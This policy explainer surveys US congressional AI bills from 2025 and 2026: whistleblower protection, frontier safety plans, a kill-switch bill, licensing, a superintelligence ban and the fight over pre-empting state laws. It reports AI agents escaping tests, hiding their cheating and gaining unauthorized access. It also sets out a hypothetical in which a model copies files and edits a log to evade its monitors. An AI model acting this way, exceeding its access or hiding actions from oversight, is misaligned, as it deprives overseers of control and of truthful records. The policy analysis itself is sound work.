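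Advocates of open models, whose weights anyone can download and change, would object that a developer cannot withdraw published weights if the government finds a violation, whereas a company selling access to a model can switch it off. It is unclear whether the daily fine would stop after the day of publication or continue for as long as copies circulated. The developer could presumably end the violation by handing over what the Secretary had asked for, but it might still owe a large sum for a misunderstanding. The bill also covers anyone who "substantially modifies" a model above the threshold, which could include a university laboratory unable to pay $1 million a day.

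The usual reply is that testing before release matters most for open models, because nobody can withdraw them afterward, and that their developers have less to lose from sharing the weights with the government, since they plan to publish them anyway. This doesn't help the university laboratory, though Congress could give it an exemption or a lower fine. Foreign competition would also remain a problem, because an American open-model company would face the fines, while a Chinese developer with no American business could publish weights abroad and ignore the fines. MIRI raised the broader problem that superintelligence developed anywhere would threaten everyone. It wanted the Secretary's plan to cover how the United States could get assurance about development abroad, most likely through international agreements.

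Biometric Update cites a warning by Daniel Ho of Stanford that testing before release is important "but it is not enough". Ho urged lawmakers to add a system for reporting harmful events after a model is in use. S. 2938 would give Congress annual updates but would not make companies report accidents. Cantwell's framework would require developers to report safety incidents, including cases where a model unsafely improves itself without human instruction. But when she published the framework, it had no legislative text, and her staff had not settled how to enforce it.

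## The bill to protect AI workers who report dangers

Under S. 2938, the Energy Department could ask for a model only if it knew the model existed. Employees usually know about a new model, and any problems found in testing, before officials do. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, S. 1792, would make it harder for companies to punish workers who tell the government. It would not require anyone to test a model, and it would cost nothing to a company that never retaliated. By June 2026, seven senators had sponsored or cosponsored S. 1792, and three had done so for S. 2938.

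### Dangers that break no law

No general federal law protects whistleblowers in private companies. Congress has instead written protections for one industry at a time, including nuclear energy in 1978, airlines in 2000 and Wall Street in 2010, as Luskin recounts in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*. AI workers have had to rely mostly on state law. In California, where most frontier developers have their headquarters, the main statute protects workers who report a violation of any law to the government or inside the company.

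A company can do something dangerous without breaking a law. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* gives the example of a company that releases a model after its own tests show that the model could help someone make biological weapons. An employee who told the government would have had no protection under California's main statute unless the release was illegal. Trade secret law has the same gap. Since 2016, it has protected people from lawsuits and prosecution for giving a trade secret to an official in confidence, but only if they do so to report a suspected violation of law.

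Contracts could also discourage AI workers from speaking out. In May 2024 the public learned that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign agreements never to criticize the company, even on the basis of public facts. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. One researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused and put nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI apologized and promised not to enforce the terms, but the law still allowed other companies to write similar ones. In June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a "right to warn" about AI. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws cover illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

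Grassley had worked on whistleblower laws since the 1980s. In 2024 his office obtained a complaint that whistleblowers had sent to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. As Luskin describes it, the complaint alleged that OpenAI's agreements made workers get approval before disclosing information to federal authorities and give up any government reward for the disclosure. Grassley wrote to Sam Altman that year about the allegedly illegal agreements. His letter was about whether workers could talk to the government, a concern that did not depend on any view of superintelligence. In a 2025 interview, published by the Senate Judiciary Committee as *Grassley Discusses AI Whistleblower Protection Act During "A Starting Point" Interview*, he said that AI whistleblowers had since come to him to say "that things aren't right".

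### What the bill would protect

Grassley introduced S. 1792 on May 15, 2025, with the Democrats Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz and the Republicans Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley. Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, who had led the House AI task force, introduced a companion bill, H.R. 3460, the same day. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) has the same operative text as the Senate version.

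The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would protect workers who report any violation of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI. It would also protect those who report an "AI security vulnerability", a lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire AI at or near the state of the art, such as a poorly guarded copy of a leading model's weights.

The clause that fills the gap would let workers report a company's failure to "appropriately respond" to a "substantial and specific" danger that AI poses to national security or to public health or safety. The company need not have broken any law, and the worker needs only a reasonable belief that the failure occurred. The bill does not mention loss of control, but this clause is broad enough to include it. The clause covers dangers from developing AI as well as from deploying it, so an OpenAI employee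 who saw agents getting onto the internet without permission in May 2026 could have reported it if the company's response seemed inadequate.

The bill would protect workers who report dangers to a regulator, the attorney general, a law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. It would also cover reports to a supervisor or to a colleague with the authority to investigate. It would not protect workers who go to the press or the public, so it would not have covered the 2024 open letter.

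The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors of almost any business, not only AI developers, but they can use it only against an employer that pays them. If OpenAI punished a METR researcher by cutting off access to its models, the researcher could not use the bill against OpenAI, because METR pays the researcher's salary. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali et al., 2026) proposes extending coverage to anyone with access to a nonpublic AI system under a written agreement.

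Workers could not waive these rights by contract. An employer could not use a nondisclosure agreement to defeat a worker's claim, nor could it force the worker into private arbitration before the worker sought relief.

### An engineer reports a test result

Suppose an engineer at an AI company in Texas finds that a new model can guide a novice through making a nerve agent. She tells her manager. The company adds a filter, which she bypasses in minutes, and then releases the model. She sends the test result to her representative in Congress, and the company fires her on March 1, citing poor performance.

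She would probably lose under existing law. No federal law clearly forbids the release, and Texas courts let employers fire most workers for almost any reason, with a narrow exception for those who refuse to commit a crime.

Both of her reports went to people listed in S. 1792. She would have to show that she reasonably believed the danger was substantial and specific and that the filter was not an appropriate response. Her success in getting around the filter would be good evidence.

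She would then file a complaint with the Labor Department. The bill uses the procedure from the aviation whistleblower law of 2000, which gives her 90 days from her dismissal, until May 30, to file. Summaries of the bill tend to miss this deadline. LegisLetter's *S. 1792* (2026), a page on a bill-tracking site, lists the deadline as six years, or three years from when the worker learns the facts, up to a maximum of ten years, and Gitau and colleagues give the same figures. Those limits apply only to lawsuits, and she could not sue without first complaining to the department. A worker who relied on the summaries could therefore miss the 90-day deadline and lose her case.

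She would only have to show that her report was a contributing factor in her dismissal. The company would then lose unless it had clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. A series of good performance reviews would make that hard to prove.

If she filed on March 31 and the department had not made a final decision by September 27, 180 days later, she could sue the company in federal court and ask for a jury. She would probably get that chance, because the aviation law allows 60 days for an investigation, 30 days for either side to object, and 120 days after a hearing for a final order. Those periods add up to 210 days, not counting the hearing itself.

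If she won, she would get her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. Say she earned $560,000 a year, half in salary and half in shares, close to the median Gitau and colleagues cite for engineers at Anthropic. If she won 18 months after her dismissal and had found no other work, her lost salary would be $420,000 and the company would owe her $840,000. If the court also counted the shares, the company would owe her $1.68 million. The bill does not say whether shares count as back pay. Gitau and colleagues found the case law unsettled and want the bill to name equity.

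None of this would take the model off the market. The bill creates no office to receive reports and requires nobody to investigate them, although LawAI had recommended that any federal law include a formal reporting process. Her representative in Congress could write to the company, as members did after the Hugging Face incident, but the company could reply vaguely, as OpenAI did.

### Objections and replies

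A law that protected every disclosure would let competitors get a company's secrets by hiring its employees. LawAI adds that publicizing how a model does something dangerous could help other people copy it. S. 1792 avoids most of these problems by protecting only reports to officials and inside the company. Grassley said in his interview that the bill was not about ending companies' right to confidentiality, and compared the government's role in free enterprise to a referee's.

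A worker could send a company's most sensitive test results to any of 535 congressional offices, and the bill has no rules for keeping the results secure. LawAI suggests that a law could limit protection to reports made to a designated government office. This would keep the secrets safer, but if the office belonged to the executive branch, workers would depend on an administration that might not want their reports.

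The bill may also give too little protection to workers who disclose trade secrets when they report a danger. It covers only a "lawful act", and the 2016 immunity for disclosing trade secrets applies only to reports of suspected violations of law. The company in Texas could argue that the engineer's disclosure was illegal, and so not protected by the bill, because she reported a danger and not a suspected violation. A court might reject this argument because it would defeat much of the bill's purpose. Congress could settle the matter by extending the immunity to any report the bill covers.

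The phrase "substantial and specific danger" is harder to criticize as vague than the words around it. It comes from the law that protects federal employees, and courts have interpreted it for more than three decades. Bullock and Arnold (2025) note in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that it would probably exclude general fears about the future. But "failure to appropriately respond" has no precedent in federal whistleblower law, according to Gitau and colleagues. They would delete those words because they worry that an employer could cite even a cosmetic response as proof that the worker had nothing to report.

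They overstate the burden when they write that a worker would have to establish both the danger and the inadequate response, since a reasonable belief in both would be enough. The requirement also keeps the bill from protecting a worker who sends Congress the details of a danger that the company has already found and fixed. Defining an appropriate response might be better than deleting the requirement.

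The objection that S. 1792 duplicates existing law became stronger in September 2025, when California enacted its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The act protects some reports of dangers even when they break no law. But late amendments narrowed the group of workers it covers, as Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. In *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers*, Gantt compares the California law with the federal bill and concludes that Congress should still act.

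| | California's general law | California's 2025 AI law | S. 1792 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Employees in California | Employees in California who handle the risk of critical safety incidents at frontier developers | Employees and independent contractors nationwide |
| Dangers that break no law | Not covered | Only a specific and substantial danger from a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, through listed causes | A substantial and specific danger to which the company has not responded appropriately |

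Neither California law would protect the engineer in Texas. Even in California, she might not qualify under the newer one if safety was not part of her job. The bill would still overlap with California law for safety staff at the largest companies, but two remedies for the same dismissal would be a minor burden, since a company could avoid both by not retaliating.

Several supporters think the bill should do more. Sayidali and colleagues point out that the bill makes a restrictive agreement unenforceable only after someone has spoken, while many workers will read the agreement and stay silent. The SEC punishes companies simply for imposing such agreements, and one company paid $18 million. Gitau and colleagues note that many AI workers are in the country on visas that depend on their employer, and the bill does not address immigration status. Luskin would also protect reports that a company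 had broken its own safety rules, which would matter for frontier developers because their safety commitments are often voluntary.

### Why it attracted more members than testing

S. 1792 would require much less of companies than S. 2938. It would not delay a release, set a compute threshold or give an agency a model's weights, so members who opposed new regulation could support it. Obernolte sponsored the House bill while he was the main force behind the proposal to stop states from enforcing their AI laws, according to Bullock and Arnold. Dean Ball, who called S. 2938 a "veto point", had reacted favorably to a California whistleblower bill.

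Members could also support the bill for different reasons. Whistleblower protection had long appealed to Democrats as a labor issue, and LawAI thought Republicans had become interested because of growing conservative distrust of big technology companies and the OpenAI dispute. More than 30 senators from both parties belonged to a caucus on whistleblower protection. The clause on stolen technology suited members worried about China. BillTrack50 lists John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, among the House sponsors.

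In *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025), Coons said that technology companies knew much more about the harms of their products than regulators or the public did. He wanted Congress to learn when AI "poses a substantial danger to public safety". Grassley spoke of transparency and helping Congress keep up with the industry. Neither senator mentioned loss of control or weapons.

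S. 1792 had a wider coalition than the testing bill, but Grassley was the only Republican senator it added. Hawley and Blackburn backed both bills. The other four senators behind S. 1792 were Democrats, including Elissa Slotkin, who joined after the bill's introduction. Two Republicans and six Democrats sponsored the House companion.

Only two of the seven senators, Hawley and Slotkin, were on the forum author's January 2026 list of members who took AGI seriously. Sponsoring S. 1792 is therefore better evidence that a member wanted to know about dangers from AI than that the member already feared a catastrophe. At least one clearly worried senator, Richard Blumenthal, was not a sponsor.

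### Where the bill stood in late 2026

The Senate referred S. 1792 to the Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions Committee because the bill concerns employment. Grassley chairs the Judiciary Committee, so he could not schedule a markup and had to persuade Bill Cassidy, the Republican who chairs the labor committee. In 2025, 22 groups wrote to Cassidy in support of the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. By June 2026, Hawley was still the only one of the labor committee's 23 members to have signed on, and no senator had done so in more than eight months. The House sent H.R. 3460 to its Education and Workforce Committee, which neither Obernolte nor Lieu chairs.

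Whistleblower protection was not the obstacle. Congress had passed other recent whistleblower laws unanimously or without controversy, the National Law Review noted. In 2026 the Senate passed a bill by Grassley and Gary Peters to strengthen protections for federal contractors, Grassley said in remarks collected by Capitol Releases. There was also little sign of organized opposition. Bullock and Arnold saw no substantial industry pushback in mid-2025, and a year later LegisLetter listed only one organization lobbying on the bill, the software trade group BSA. BSA's eight filings do not show whether it supported or opposed the bill.

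Supporters tried to get around the committees. In May 2026 Lieu introduced a broader AI bill, with Obernolte's backing, that included whistleblower protections but would not require testing or override state laws. Lieu told CNBC that the bill "is not designed to be controversial" (article reproduced by the Office of Representative Ted Lieu as *AI bill would crack down on deepfake distribution and protect whistleblowers*, 2026). Sayidali and colleagues report that a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act also had whistleblower provisions.

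In June, Grassley and Coons offered nearly the same text as S. 1792 as an amendment to the annual defense bill, a route that Sayidali and colleagues considered the proposal's best chance of a vote. But amendments are easy to file, and the Congressional Record (2026) lists at least 90 connected with the defense bill for June 24 alone. Each was "ordered to lie on the table", which means it goes no further unless the Senate takes it up.

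S. 1792 and its companion were still pending late that summer, according to Smulison's *The Future of AI Regulation*, an article for the National Whistleblower Center. In September, AI company staff warned publicly that the technology could cause human extinction, and lawmakers became more willing to regulate it, according to McDaniel's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026). There is little sign that this helped S. 1792. Senate negotiators were instead discussing requiring AI companies to show that they were taking reasonable precautions against harm, according to Rozen's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Neither chamber had passed the whistleblower bill by early December. The bill protects specific reports made to officials or inside a company, so it would have done little for staff who issued general warnings in public.

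## Bills that would let the government block or shut down a model

In the second half of 2026, members of Congress proposed several bills that would let the government stop a model's release solely because the model was dangerous. Neither S. 2938, the 2025 testing bill, nor the whistleblower bill would allow this. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 4 issue of the newsletter Transformer, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) judged two of the newest bills to be the strongest and most comprehensive so far.

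Together, the proposals would give the government four main powers, from mildest to strongest: to make developers publish safety plans, to order a shutdown in an emergency, to require approval before a release, and to ban a class of system.

### Making developers publish safety plans

Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026, with two more members from each party. They took it from the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft they had released in June. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on LessWrong, notes that seven weeks from draft to bill is fast for Congress.

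The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the usual threshold of 10^26 computing operations, counting both the original training and later fine-tuning. A developer's duties under the bill depend on its size. A "large" developer has taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion.

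The bill would require every large developer to write, publish and follow a safety plan for all its frontier models. The plan would explain how the company judges whether a model could cause a catastrophe, and how it then decides whether to release the model or use it internally. An outside auditor would check each year whether the company was following its plan. The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. The incident counts only if the model helped with a weapon, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.

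A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for the plans, but each company would choose its own risk thresholds. Very large developers would also face assessments by independent organizations that the Commerce Department licenses. The assessors would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. Suppose a model would probably bring $200 billion in benefits but had a 1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is:

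0.01 × $10 trillion = $100 billion

The model would pass, and would still pass at any chance of disaster below 2 percent. Many people would want a stricter limit. Nobody can estimate either number well for a new model, so the result would depend heavily on who made the estimates.

The Under Secretary could raise the computation threshold but not lower it. If better methods made smaller training runs dangerous, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

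Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the June draft combined these duties with a three-year preemption of state laws. The American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* says the preemption would have covered state laws on developing frontier models, including rules on training, evaluation and release. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported that the sponsors' summary of the July bill also promised uniform national standards in place of a patchwork of state rules.

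Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reported that Suhas Subramanyam, one of the Democratic cosponsors, pushed in August for a September markup and for new language on containing models. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

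By December Trahan had revised the bill. Her version would let the government block dangerous models and would leave stronger state laws in place. It sets no binding federal safety standards, and Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three main bills then under discussion. Obernolte has not joined the revised bill, though Trahan said they were still talking. He had led the effort to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws, so he may be withholding his support for now because she dropped preemption.

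### Ordering a shutdown in an emergency

Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day as the FRONTIER Act, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) has a drafting date of July 13, so the sponsors were working on it before the public knew about the incident.

The bill covers an AI system if it took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop and if the company offers it to outsiders and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the Department of Homeland Security would have to write rules requiring these companies to be able to cut off users, stop a model from running and shut it down completely. The companies would also have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning about it.

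Four kinds of event would count as a covered incident:

- The system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It enters a "loss-of-control scenario", which means pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

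After consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of Homeland Security could determine that such an incident had occurred and order a proportionate response, up to a shutdown. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, warn users where practicable and confirm that it had obeyed. The department would verify compliance and report to Congress on each order. Penalties could reach $20 million a day for ignoring an order and $2 million for other violations.

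Early descriptions of the bill differ from its text on when the department could issue an order. Reuters wrote of models that put human life or the economy at risk, but the power is broader than that, because only one of the four kinds of incident requires any harm. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) refers to systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", but a dangerous ability would not be enough, because the department could issue an order only after an incident.

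The bill also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Some exclusion makes sense because testers provoke bad behavior on purpose, but this one might cover the incidents that the bill's supporters use to promote it. OpenAI's agents escaped during a cybersecurity test, and *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), an opinion piece supporting the bill, also cites three cases in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access to outside companies during cybersecurity evaluations. Either company could argue that the law didn't apply. The government could reply that a test is over once a model leaves the controlled environment. The bill's definition of red-teaming supports that reply, but the bill doesn't define "other structured testing". Adding a sentence that covers escapes from tests would settle the matter.

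Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in October, in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, that Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said he supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue". In January, the forum count of members' statements had listed him as taking AGI seriously but worrying mostly about China. His remark does not commit him to this bill, but it suggests that his concerns had widened.

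### Requiring approval before release

A government can let a company release a model unless officials object, or it can forbid the release until officials agree. The difference matters most when officials are slow or undecided, because the company can then release the model only under the first approach.

Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, chose the second approach in the MONITOR Act, which would create a licensing system for advanced models. Independent organizations would evaluate the models, and nobody could release one without approval. Targeted News Service carried his announcement of the bill on December 3. In September, Schiff (2026) had praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*. He wrote that he had been hearing for years about an existential threat to humankind, and doubted that all his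 colleagues had been listening.

Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. The administration's June policy was voluntary, but by December its new Super Intelligence Force, led by the Director of National Intelligence, had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors.

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three main December bills with sponsors from both parties. Its sponsors are the Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and the Utah Republican Celeste Maloy. They released an outline on November 19 and a discussion draft on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before their release or internal use. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block the release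 of any model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties.

The draft would also let CAISI put "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" of frontier models or on the inputs to developing them. CAISI could require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated AI research. At hearings in 2025, Beall and Hammond had warned about AI that builds its own successors, but no earlier bill had addressed this so directly.

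Senators were also considering controls on releases. Before OpenAI's disclosure, Mark Warner had proposed making companies submit their most powerful models to the National Security Agency for testing before release. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that an unreleased Senate draft would let officials block unsafe models and would override state AI laws.

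The three December bills all leave stronger state laws in place. Advocacy groups had asked Senate leaders for this in a September 16 letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), that also called for mandatory independent audits and binding government standards. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to meeting all three demands, while Trahan's revised bill lacks the binding standards.

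Schiff wrote that the largest AI companies were "clamoring for regulation", but at least one of them, Anthropic, wanted something milder. It circulated a draft bill that leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, considered the draft much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and argued that it might even make preventing the release of a dangerous model legally harder than before.

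### Banning superintelligence

A bill that Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar unveiled on September 23 would outlaw AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or is capable of destroying humanity, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Barrett's *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) reports that the ban would be permanent and that the bill would create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry.

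The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until the new department had issued safety rules. After that, developers would have to submit plans before starting work on a model and get final approval before releasing it to the public. Casar said the pause would not apply to all AI, and expressed hope for medical breakthroughs.

The ban on "superintelligence precursor characteristics" would be the hardest part of the bill to apply. These characteristics include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Some existing models may already qualify, since OpenAI's agents had tried to hide their cheating. Under a broad reading, the bill would therefore ban many of today's most advanced models as well as future superintelligence. A narrow reading would require someone, presumably the new department,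 to decide how much deception is too much.

Even some sympathetic groups withheld full support. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

### The bills side by side

Three of the six versions below have sponsors from both parties. All five of their Republican sponsors are in the House.

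| Bill | Sponsors | Agency | Trigger | Power | State law | Start | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (original) | **Bipartisan:** Obernolte (R), Trahan (D), two more from each party | Commerce | Developer's size and model's training computation | Published safety plans, audits and assessments | June draft overrode state frontier-model laws for three years | Plans due after one year | Introduced July 23, 2026 |
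| AI Kill Switch Act | **Bipartisan:** Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Homeland Security | Loss of control, concealment or another covered incident | Emergency limits or shutdown | Overrides only public-records laws | Rules due in 90 days | Introduced July 23, 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | **Not bipartisan:** Trahan (D) | Commerce | Dangerous model | Block the model | Leaves stronger laws in place | – | Under discussion in December 2026 |
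| SAFE AI Act | **Bipartisan:** Beyer (D), Jacobs (D), Maloy (R) | Commerce | Unacceptable danger; for emergency orders, serious and immediate danger | Block or halt the model | Leaves stronger laws in place | Emergency orders almost at once; most rules after 18 months | Discussion draft, December 2, 2026 |
| MONITOR Act | **Not bipartisan:** Schiff (D) | Commerce | Planned release of an advanced model | No release without approval | Leaves stronger laws in place | – | Announced December 3, 2026 |
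| Superintelligence ban | **Not bipartisan:** Sanders (I), Casar (D) | New AI department | Superintelligence or a precursor trait | Ban, pause and approval before release | – | Pause lasts until the department issues rules | Unveiled September 23, 2026 |

### One incident under each bill

Suppose a very large developer is using an unreleased model to write code for its next one. On March 1, engineers find that the model has copied files to a supplier's server without permission and edited a log so that the company's monitoring software would miss the copying. Nobody is hurt, and no customer has ever used the model.

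The original FRONTIER Act would hold the company to its own published plan. The company would have to stop a model caught deceiving its monitors if the plan required it, but engineers could keep using the model if the plan only promised an investigation. An independent assessor could later prescribe corrective action. Trahan's revision would let the government block a dangerous model, but officials would have no binding federal standard for judging this one.

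The AI Kill Switch Act would probably not apply at first, because the company does not offer this model to outsiders or earn $500 million from it. Editing the log is clearly concealment, though, and the exclusion for testing would not matter because the model was doing ordinary work. The department could rewrite the definitions of covered companies and systems, which might make the act apply. If it did, the company would have to report the incident by March 16 and could receive a shutdown order. Defying the order for ten days could cost the company $200 million.

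Moran's separate proposal, the AI Incident Reporting Act, might reach the Commerce Department faster. It would require developers of the most advanced models to report safety incidents to the department within seven days, and the department would have 48 hours to tell Congress about the most serious ones.

The MONITOR Act's licensing rule applies to releases, so it would probably do little until the company wanted to sell the model. Of the bills short of a ban, the SAFE AI Act would do the most. Once its main rules took effect, government evaluators would have tested the model before the company used it, and might have noticed that it hid things. The company would be liable for any damage to the supplier. The Secretary of Commerce could also stop the model at once, but only if the edited log and copied files counted as a "serious and immediate danger".

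Under the Sanders–Casar bill, the company could not keep the model if editing the log showed a forbidden ability to deceive humans, no matter how useful the model was or how little damage it had done.

### What critics fear and how sponsors answer

Approval rules could delay good models along with bad ones, especially if the office in charge is as small as CAISI. In the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Maloy says companies should be able to show "they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use. This is a good argument for testing, but it leaves open how a small office would keep up. A firm deadline for officials, like the 90 days in the 2024 Senate bill, would better address the risk of delay.

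Safety advocates worry instead about the delay before the SAFE AI Act takes effect. Most of it would not apply for 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues call its biggest problem. If the president signed it on July 1, 2027, most of its rules would begin on January 1, 2029, less than three weeks before the end of his term, leaving nearly all the enforcement to the next administration. Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text, which means they could still shorten the delay.

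False alarms are the main weakness of the AI Kill Switch Act, because AI agents often do things that nobody intended. A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, and the Secretary would then have five days to decide. The order would stay in force throughout, so a company that earned $10 billion a year from a model would lose about $190 million in a week. A company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington, which might act sooner.

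The bill requires orders to be proportionate, so the department could slow a model down or disable one capability instead of shutting it off. The department would also have to consider, when writing its rules, whether such measures could disrupt critical infrastructure. That requirement matters most for emergency orders, but the bill does not explicitly repeat it for them. If hospitals or power companies depended on a model, turning it off suddenly could do more damage than the incident that prompted the order.

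A president could also use these powers to punish a company he disliked or protect one he favored. The Commerce Department's action against Anthropic in June 2026 makes this a realistic concern. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the official who issued an order would also hear the first appeal, and an appeal that received no response would be treated as denied. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary, whereas the official in the 2024 bill would have needed Senate confirmation.

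Jacobs and her cosponsors promise due process and describe the emergency authority in their AI Kill Switch Act as "targeted". The bill would provide court review and a report to Congress on every order, which is more than Anthropic got in June. But like S. 2938, it would not change how the government can use export controls.

President Trump objected most forcefully on the grounds of foreign competition. In September he told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and rejected what he called a globalist scheme to control AI. Members who supported milder bills tried to show that safety was compatible with winning. Obernolte said his bill would keep the United States "the global leader in AI". In *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue*, Moran said, "AI is going to keep advancing, and it should." Their case is fairly strong, since a shutdown capability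 costs a company little until someone uses it.

Sanders and Casar have a harder case to make, because their pause would bind American companies while Chinese ones carried on. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the tech industry, opposed a mandatory pause without an international agreement. He replied that no other industry gets to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. That argument supports regulation but does not address what China would do during a pause. The bill tries to address this through diplomacy, directing the new department to work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence. Sanders also urged Trump to negotiate limits with Xi Jinping, but the domestic pause would take effect whether or not such talks had succeeded.

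Open models would be as much of a problem for these bills as for S. 2938, and Lieu seemed to recognize this in August. In *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), he argued that his bill should pass that year because "advanced closed-weight models", whose developers keep the weights private, were already hacking other companies.

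## The votes on blocking state AI laws

The best-known recorded vote on AI in the 119th Congress was a 99-to-1 vote on state laws. In 2025, Republican leaders tried to stop states from enforcing their own AI rules, first through the budget bill and then through the annual defense bill. These attempts mattered for catastrophic risk because President Trump had revoked the federal reporting rule for frontier models, so any new binding rule would probably have to come from a state.

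### The ten-year ban in the House bill

On May 11, 2025, Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, released his committee's part of Trump's tax and spending bill. It included a ten-year moratorium on state and local enforcement of any law "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision*. Guthrie said the language came from Jay Obernolte and other members of the House AI task force, according to Privacy Daily's *House Commerce Passes AI Moratorium Text Despite Mounting State Opposition* (2025).

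States could have kept laws that made AI easier to deploy. R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* explains that general laws, such as a ban on deceiving consumers, could also have applied to AI if they treated it like other systems doing comparable work. But a state could not have enforced a law requiring frontier developers to write safety plans, because that duty would fall on AI companies alone.

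*US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation* (Hendrix, 2025) reports that an amendment to remove the moratorium failed in committee. The official record, *Full Committee Markup* (House Energy and Commerce Committee, 2025), lists three Democratic amendments to the part of the bill containing the moratorium, each of which failed 24 to 29. The committee then approved that part 29 to 24. These totals fit a party-line split. They are arguably a better guide to who wanted the moratorium than the later Senate vote, because the moratorium's supporters had not yet given up on it.

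The full House passed the bill on May 22 by 215 to 214, after adding an exemption for state laws that impose criminal penalties, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. That vote is almost no evidence of members' views on AI, because the bill was mainly about taxes and spending, and at least one member who voted for it did not know it contained the moratorium.

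Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, announced on June 3 that she had missed the two pages containing the ban and would have voted no if she had seen them. If no other vote had changed, the bill would have failed 214 to 215. The Washington Examiner reported that she also promised to oppose the final bill if it still contained the ban, a serious threat to leaders who had won by one vote. Speaker Mike Johnson considered the provision vital for national security and suggested that it would stay, according to *Speaker Johnson, Marjorie Taylor Greene at Loggerheads on Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Caldwell, 2025).

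### The case for one national standard

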